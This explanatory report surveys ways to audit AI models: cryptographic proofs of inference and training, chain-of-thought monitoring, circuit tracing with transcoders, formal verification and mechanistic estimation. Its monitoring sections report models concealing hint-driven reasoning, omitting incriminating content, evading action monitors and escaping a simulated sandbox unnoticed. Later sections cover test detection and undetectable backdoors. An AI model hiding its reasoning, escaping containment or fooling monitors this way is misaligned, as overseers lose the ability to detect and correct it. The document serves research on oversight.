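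Proofs are already fairly cheap. At $2 an hour for an H100 GPU, a proof made in a batch of 24 costs about half a cent. An auditor who requested proofs for 300 random answers would probably catch a provider that cheats on 1% of its answers. Those proofs would cost the provider about $1.55 in GPU time, and the auditor could check them in about an hour and a half. The provider would have to keep a record of every request, since it couldn't know which ones the auditor would choose.

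### Limits and possible uses of FlashProve

The most restrictive limit is length. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, so one of M's 1,000-token answers would barely fit, and an agent's session, which can run to a million tokens, would not.

Customers also won't wait a minute or more for every reply, so the provider answers first and produces the proof afterwards on separate hardware. If an attacker has taken over the server, a customer may act on a malicious answer before the check fails, and the check can't undo a leak of secrets through an answer.

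Anthropic's researchers describe the work as "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. Such a system would still benefit labs by helping them detect insiders who tamper with a model in use (*AViD Workshop 2026*).

Instead of attestation, evaluators could also use proofs tied to the same commitment to confirm that the public M has the same weights as the one they tested.

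Anthropic's researchers also suggest proving that a search found nothing. For example, before releasing a software change, a company could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens checking the change for security flaws without finding any. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about two and a half hours to produce the proofs. With the present limit, however, the search would have to be split into about 1,000 short attempts, and a model might miss a flaw it could find in one long investigation.

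Governments could require data centres to prove that they serve only approved models. If a treaty restricted the training of more powerful models, a company could also use such proofs to show that its chips had been busy answering requests. But the proofs would show only that the company answered the requests, so it could still be training a model on other chips.

### Checking the checker

Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work on FlashProve, and people would find it hard to review every choice it made. The team therefore wrote the main security claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. 杨 reports that Lean makes up about 95% of the published code, or nearly 400 megabytes.

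The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The team also wrote two programs that check FlashProve's proofs. The Lean program is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program is fast enough for daily use. The two agreed on every proof in the tests, which is good evidence that the C++ program works correctly but doesn't guarantee that they will always agree.

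The system thus has three versions: the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that people run. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise all three match. A computer can confirm that the Lean proofs are valid, but a person still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they mean what the paper claims. If a definition in Lean were slightly too weak, the theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee less than readers think. The team published an interactive tool to help with that review.

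The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. This matters more to the provider than to customers, because a bug in the prover could leak information about the secret weights, whereas a sound verifier will reject a false claim even if the prover has bugs.

### Proofs about training

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 training operations for models that may pose systemic risks, and regulators have to rely on developers' own figures. A proof could replace those figures, but training is much harder to prove than a single answer because a large run involves millions of steps, each of which also adjusts the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that needed about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of further training on a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost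 of a full training run by about 500,000.

Their own proposal, from June 2026, avoids most of that overhead by proving only the parts that an auditor asks about. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, the graphics processors keep hashing selected intermediate results, and the developer publishes those hashes too. A separate device records hashes of the data that passes between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of results for a run that never took place.

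The auditor can then challenge a particular step. The developer reloads the weights from that point, repeats the step and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the published hashes. The proof confirms that the intermediate results are the ones the developer committed to, then checks only a random sample of the operations that connect them. It works in the graphics processor's own floating-point format, so the developer wouldn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. The developer could also prove cumulative claims, such as that the total compute has stayed below a legal limit.

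Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making training repeat exactly slowed it by 1.6–8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Calculating the hashes added 1.6–3.3%, which they expect to reduce to 0.5–1.5% with better code. They project a total overhead of about 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a training budget of $100 million. That figure excludes the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has yet run the complete system. They expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until the middle of 2029.

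The paper lists 13 unsolved problems. One arises when several processors share the work of a single layer, as they often do in large runs. Exact repetition then reduced the speed at which those processors exchange data by 64–89%, and the proposed fix is a new kernel that hasn't been written yet. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Maverick.

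### What a valid proof guarantees

A proof that passes every check could in principle be false, because a cheating prover could be lucky. M's 1,000 refusals could also be partly luck, but the risk with a cryptographic proof is far smaller. The refusals are also evidence only about similar requests. In sumcheck, the random numbers come after the prover has fixed its claim, so the limit on its chances applies to every false claim and every way of cheating, including ones that nobody has thought of.

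The guarantee depends on assumptions that an auditor can list. The hash function must have no weakness that anyone can find, and the program that checks the proofs must follow the protocol. The auditor also has to know the whole input. If M's operator adds a secret system prompt to every question, a proof about the question alone can't be valid, so the operator has to disclose the system prompt or at least publish a commitment to it.

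The proof also doesn't depend on whether the answer is good. If M gave somebody a working recipe for a nerve agent, its developer could prove that M wrote the recipe as easily as it could prove that M wrote a refusal.

A proof that model M computed a refusal correctly does not explain why M refused. A zero-knowledge proof gives the customer less information than a full trace would, because it hides every intermediate number. Finding out why M refused requires access to those numbers and a way to interpret them.

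## Tracing why a model gave an answer

An auditor who re-runs M on the question about the chemical can save every number behind the refusal, but that record doesn't explain why M refused. An explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the outcome. If M refused because the question named the chemical, it would have answered a version without the name. The auditor can test this by deleting the name and running M again. If M now answers, the name mattered, but the test doesn't show how the name led to the refusal. M may have identified the substance as a weapon, or it may have reacted to a word that usually came before refusals in its training.

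Auditors look for the missing steps in two places: the text that a model writes before it answers, and the numbers inside the model.

### Written reasoning as an audit trail

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence for each token. It can do more steps by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back when it generates later tokens. Long reasoning may therefore have to pass through text that an auditor can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions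 and outputs alone.

A model's written reasoning is also output, and it can leave out whatever influenced the answer. Researchers have measured this by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The team also trained models in several set-ups where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most set-ups they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

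If M's reasoning mentions the chemical's name, that is some evidence that the name mattered, but an instruction in the system prompt may have affected the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. A transcript can set out every step of a calculation correctly and still omit the user's remark that decided the answer. Following a hint also takes little work, so a model can do it without writing it down. The paper reports that monitoring can fail even on problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

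*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One is that the monitor, usually another model that reads the reasoning, catches the harm. The monitor can fail to do this because it is too weak, because it colludes with the model it is watching, or because that model evades it. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition so that outsiders can see where monitoring first failed.

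### Reasoning without visible text

Two reports from late 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of the first stage of training, so developers can't easily avoid this effect. Some changes to a model's design also improved unwritten reasoning. The team calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can follow a model, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more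 intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers several times. Each extra pass gives the model more steps in sequence without any writing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend when it tested models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*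 (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

Models are also getting better at keeping things out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that they were surprisingly bad at this and that further training after the first stage made them worse, but in November Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make them better. When AISI told models to leave out specified content, recent models did so more reliably than earlier ones, although they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. More control does not always make reasoning less useful. *The First Few Tokens Matter*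 (2026) compared control and usefulness in 12 models and found that the relationship changed with the task and the test. For Astra, however, OpenAI's own standard tests showed a decline in usefulness. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

An auditor can watch a model's actions instead, but AISI found that this is getting harder too. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards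 switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The numbers inside M are a complete record of its computation, but they are very hard to read. A single neuron, one of the units in a feed-forward network, typically responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a more readable network to imitate part of the model, and base their explanations on this replacement network.

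A sparse autoencoder imitates the list of numbers, *h*, that represents a token at one layer. It works in two steps:

features = φ(W_enc · *h* + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec · features + b_dec ≈ *h*

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants. The function φ sets most of the features to zero. Its simplest version, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

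Suppose *h* is two numbers, 3.0 and 1.2, and the autoencoder has three features. Feature A is the first number minus the second, which gives 1.8. Feature B is the second minus the first, which gives −1.8, so φ sets it to 0. Feature C is the second number minus 0.2, which gives 1.0. To rebuild *h*, each unit of A adds 1 to the first number, each unit of B adds 1 to the second, and each unit of C adds 1 to both. The result is 2.8 and 1.0, each 0.2 too low.

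A real autoencoder has far more features than the list has numbers, but only a few are active at once. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, uses lists of 768 numbers. One of its autoencoders has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical token. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. An auditor can then read a short list of labels, such as "mold growth" or "copyright", instead of 768 numbers.

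A transcoder uses the same formula but imitates a calculation instead of a list. It takes the input of a feed-forward network and tries to produce that network's output:

W_dec · φ(W_enc · *h* + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(*h*)

Here, MLP (multilayer perceptron) refers to the model's own feed-forward network. Because a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

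### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw these effects as a graph for one answer to one prompt. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. In one example, the model answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

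The researchers first replace all the model's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to every later one. They train it to match the original networks' outputs while keeping few features active. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token. When run in place of the original networks in a small 18-layer test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original model for only 50% of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

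They then correct the replacement for the one prompt they are studying. At every layer, they add an error term equal to the original network's output minus the transcoder's. In the two-number example, the error terms would be 0.2 and 0.2. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

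With attention fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its activation times a weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. It then contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 5.5, of which "Texas" supplies 36%, "say a capital" 55% and the unexplained error 9%. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph.

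Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 36% of the input to "say Austin", then "Dallas" supplies 18% of that input through "Texas". A program adds up these shares over every path to the answer and discards the features that contribute least. In one example, the standard setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the computation they accounted for. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. People then group similar features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A shortcut also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

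The researchers derived the graph from the replacement, so it is still a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested it by changing features inside the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the features before these tests. The method holds part of the network fixed during each change, which guarantees some agreement between the graph and the results, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Haiku's answer.

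### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

In one of the failures, Haiku refused a prompt that asked, in oddly capitalised and misspelled words, for malware that steals passwords. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. An auditor of M would most want an explanation for prompts like this one, where a user is trying to disguise a request, and these prompts also differ most from the text researchers train the replacement on.

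The method also doesn't explain attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text after the letter B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns the researchers had copied. If the test on which M scored 70% is multiple-choice, graphs of its answers could have the same gap. The graphs normally leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. For example, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and Haiku may invent an answer when this happens by mistake.

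A feature's label can be wrong even when the arrows are right. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 possible questions, and they found that several labels they had based only on sample texts were wrong. For example, a feature they had labelled as detecting sums ending in 5 was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for features involved in refusals can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible refusal.

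Tests of the whole method gave mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the corrected replacement and the original model, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers. An auditor can therefore trust a short link that has passed a test in the original model more than a long chain read off the graph.

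Anyone can try this on an open model, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for the purpose.

### The replacement is also fitted to samples

A replacement network is a statistical proxy for the model. Researchers fit it to a sample of the model's activity and measure its accuracy on other samples. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee that the replacement works in the same way as the model, or matches it on unusual prompts. Adding error terms makes the replacement match the model exactly on the prompt being studied, but it may still work differently.

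*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites two findings that add to the doubt. The features that autoencoders find in models with random weights, which have learned nothing, get readability scores similar to those of features found in trained models. And two autoencoders trained on the same model with the same data learn different features.

The researchers tested whether an explanation still holds when the text is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word with many meanings in each, and changed the text before it in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the target, and a major one has a language model rewrite the sentence. They ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the range of each internal number at the target word. Together, these ranges form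 a box around the original sentence's values. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20.

They measured the difference with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the index is 10 divided by 30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers for each of the nine replacement networks they tested, from five model families.

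| Model and type of replacement | Minor paraphrase | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
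| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.78 means that the lists share 17 or 18 features, and 0.13 means they share four or five. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, but those figures come from the worst layer of the worst network, GPT-2's autoencoder. The search also makes the results look worse than ordinary rewording would, because a box lets every number vary independently and so contains many combinations that no real sentence produces.

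The same caution applies to Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, a request for instructions on how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. For the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features of Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder concern biology, so an auditor might block the request. The permitted paraphrases include changing "someone" to "somebody". Ladner and Althoff searched the resulting box and found a point where all four biology features drop off the list, but they did not show that the sentence with "somebody" has the same effect.

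### A proven limit on the mismatch

A search can find a bad case but can't rule out a worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier, software that calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a box at once. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model if, everywhere in the box, each number it outputs is within δ of the model's. The verifier proves an upper limit on the smallest such δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit.

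For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven δ was typically below 1, about as much as a paraphrase can change the model's own numbers. Both limits rose in later layers, so the verifier's weakness alone doesn't explain the growing mismatch. The paper judges the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a calculation rather than just reproduce a list of numbers.

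Ladner and Althoff trained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder further, with a penalty on the range of errors possible anywhere in a box. This cut the proven limit by about 90% and reduced the number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the autoencoder slightly less accurate on the original sentences. The typical limit was still about 50, even though the typical box extended only 0.69 from its centre. In a separate test with very small boxes, the retrained autoencoder had a worse limit than the original.

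The retrained autoencoder's explanations were hardly more stable. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence in GPT-2's layer 6, there were only two or three that the verifier could prove stay in the top 20 throughout the box. More may stay, but an auditor can't count on them. Ladner and Althoff think that much of this instability belongs to GPT-2 itself, because the retrained autoencoder follows it much more closely. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior does.

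A change in the features alone therefore can't tell an auditor whether the explanation or the model is unstable. Either way, approving requests just because no biology feature is active would be risky. Even a perfectly faithful replacement could lack a feature for the relevant danger. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, and Ladner and Althoff have not yet managed to combine them into a proof about a whole model.

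### Models built to be read

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train a model that people can read without a replacement. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, they could then find the small set of connections the model uses for each one.

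One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one part detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except this small circuit, but it failed when they removed the circuit. They ran these tests on the model itself rather than on a second network that might work differently.

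At a given size, making a model's weights sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and M has 8 billion. Its developer couldn't make M sparse by deleting weights, and would have to train a new and probably much weaker model.

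Auditors of ordinary models such as M therefore still depend on replacement networks. Ameisen and colleagues write that even pruned graphs from these networks take considerable time and effort to understand. They hope better training, pruning and visualisation will help, and want to try training replacements directly to respond to changes as the original model does. If a graph indicated that M refused because it detected a nerve agent, an auditor would still have to change that part of M's activity and check whether the refusal went away.

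## Establishing what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried

M's developer claims that M never gives out a working recipe for a nerve agent, whatever anyone types. A correct explanation of one refusal covers only one prompt. The usual evidence for such a broad claim is a long series of tests without a failure.

### What a clean test record shows

An auditor could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3% from M's 1,000 refusals. After n random tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5% for any large n. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, so if M gets 10 million such requests a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. The auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

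The rule assumes that the auditor draws each test independently from the requests M will receive in use. Ten thousand tests made by rewording 100 requests provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones. The requests can also change after the test. Suppose M fails on one in ten requests that use a certain odd phrasing, and only one test request in 100,000 uses it. A set of 10,000 tests would probably contain none of them. If somebody then posts the phrasing online and it appears in 1% of the 10 million daily requests, M will fail 10,000 times a day, even though its weights have not changed.

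A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might still detect the test from other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

Somebody who controls the training can also hide a failure on purpose by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that testing its outputs won't reveal. However testers choose their inputs, they have practically no chance of finding one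 on which the altered model and a clean one differ, unless they have an infeasible amount of computing power. For some simple kinds of network, the team proved that even reading the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor. These theorems mean that no number of passed tests can rule out such a backdoor, though they aren't evidence that any commercial model has one.

### Calculating with ranges instead of examples

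Formal verification proves mathematically that a network meets a stated property on every input in a stated set, without relying on sampling. The simplest method starts with a range for each number in the input, then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that each later number is certain to fall within.

These ranges can be much too wide. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two identical neurons that each calculate ReLU(x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network subtracts one neuron's value from the other's, so its output is always 0. But the range for each neuron is 0 to 1, so the calculated range for the difference is −1 to 1. That range is correct, but an auditor can't use it to prove that the output stays below 0.5. The calculation ignores the fact that the two neurons always have the same value, and in a deep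 network omissions like this add up from layer to layer.

Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the input. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so the output is x − x = 0. The case where x can also be negative, say between −1 and 1, is harder because the graph of ReLU bends at 0. A verifier can enclose the graph in a triangle, in which the neuron's value is at least 0, at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier can't rule out a difference of 0.5 between the two neurons. It therefore bounds the output between −0.5 and 0.5, a range half as wide as the simple method's.

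The verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into two cases. Both neurons are 0 when x is at most 0, and both equal x when x is at least 0, so the output is exactly 0 in each case, which completes the proof. But every split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 30 neurons could produce more than a billion. Practical verifiers therefore try to split only where the ranges are too wide to determine the answer.

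Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody has a method that is fast for every network and property, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Researchers could once make the stronger claim that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so results that depended on it have lost their support, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-completeness result did not depend on the hypothesis and still stands.

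The worst case is a poor guide to typical networks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares how verifiers perform in practice. Its networks have ranged from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical question about ACAS Xu is whether the network could ever give a certain kind of advice when another aircraft is distant and slow. For image classifiers, the question is usually whether small changes to a particular picture's pixels can change its label.

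M is difficult to verify partly because it has almost 60 times as many weights as VGG16. A verifier also needs the property stated as a precise condition on the network's outputs, and nobody has written one for "a working recipe for a nerve agent". An auditor could state a narrower property, such as that M's first word stays "Sorry" when any word of a given request changes to a listed synonym, but a proof would cover only that request and its variants. Ladner and Althoff's verifier, which compared replacement networks with parts of real models, gave very loose limits even for single later layers of GPT-2.

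### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof can cover many more inputs if the people writing it know how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Max-of-K, a task in which a model reads K numbers and has to output the largest. They mainly used four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to check them all. They trained 151 small models from different random seeds, each with a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

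These models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number, so for the sequence 12, 30, 40, 41 the model puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

They then turned this description into proofs. Each proof has a program that calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any model with this design, the number can't exceed that model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. They measured the length of the proof by the number of operations in the run.

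| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on some terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof treats attention and copying as separate steps and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of every sequence of four. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the description, but have to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

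Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding, measured by how much of the model's behaviour a proof had to treat as unexplained. For proofs of the same length, more faithful descriptions of the model gave better guarantees. This suggests that proofs could be used to test explanations, since an explanation that leaves out something important will produce a weak guarantee.

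The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a description of a model leaves out ten small terms, each of which can raise or lower a logit by 0.1. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.3. Without information about how the terms combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the model is nearly always right. With more layers, these allowances can grow until the guarantee is useless.

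In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. These networks have only one hidden layer, and the task has just 14,400 possible inputs.

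### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses methods that give less certainty than a proof. A proof has to assume that unexplained errors combine in the worst way, but ARC's methods assume that the errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. An algorithm uses the model's weights to calculate a "mechanistic estimate", without treating a sample of inputs as representative.

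The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what such an estimate could achieve. Suppose a detector flags an answer as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each met by one answer in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Observing one would take about 10^18 samples, but somebody who knew how the detector worked could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply the results.

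ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling. Sampling runs the model on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error. The principle holds that for every model design M there is an estimator G, and for every set of weights θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights, such that for every ε:

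1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the model.
2. G's error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

In the second condition, x is the random part of the input that G has to average over, and E and Var stand for average and variance. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have. A second random part of the input, c, is called the context, and G sees it but whoever writes the explanation does not. Because the context is random, the explanation has to help G with many different questions about the model and can't just state one correct average for G to copy.

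Only the algorithm uses the explanation, so people don't need to understand it. It could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with an example. Suppose a function of n bits outputs either 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that the average output is 0. An algorithm then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it would count the 100 known outputs as 1 and keep the structural estimate of 0 for the rest. If the function does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't use that fact until it has the explanation.

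The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. If a simple analysis suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time, sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC reasons that some feature of the circuit must be responsible, such as several parts using the same input, and that an explanation can point to it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this is a bold claim, since it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strategies in their weights, without having them play.

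### Cumulant propagation step by step

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on untrained feed-forward networks, whose weights are random. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate each output's average over all possible inputs, given the weights of a particular network.

The method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the whole input distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants, of which the first-order ones are averages and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Covariances measure how neurons vary together. For a single neuron, the third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution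 departs from a Gaussian.

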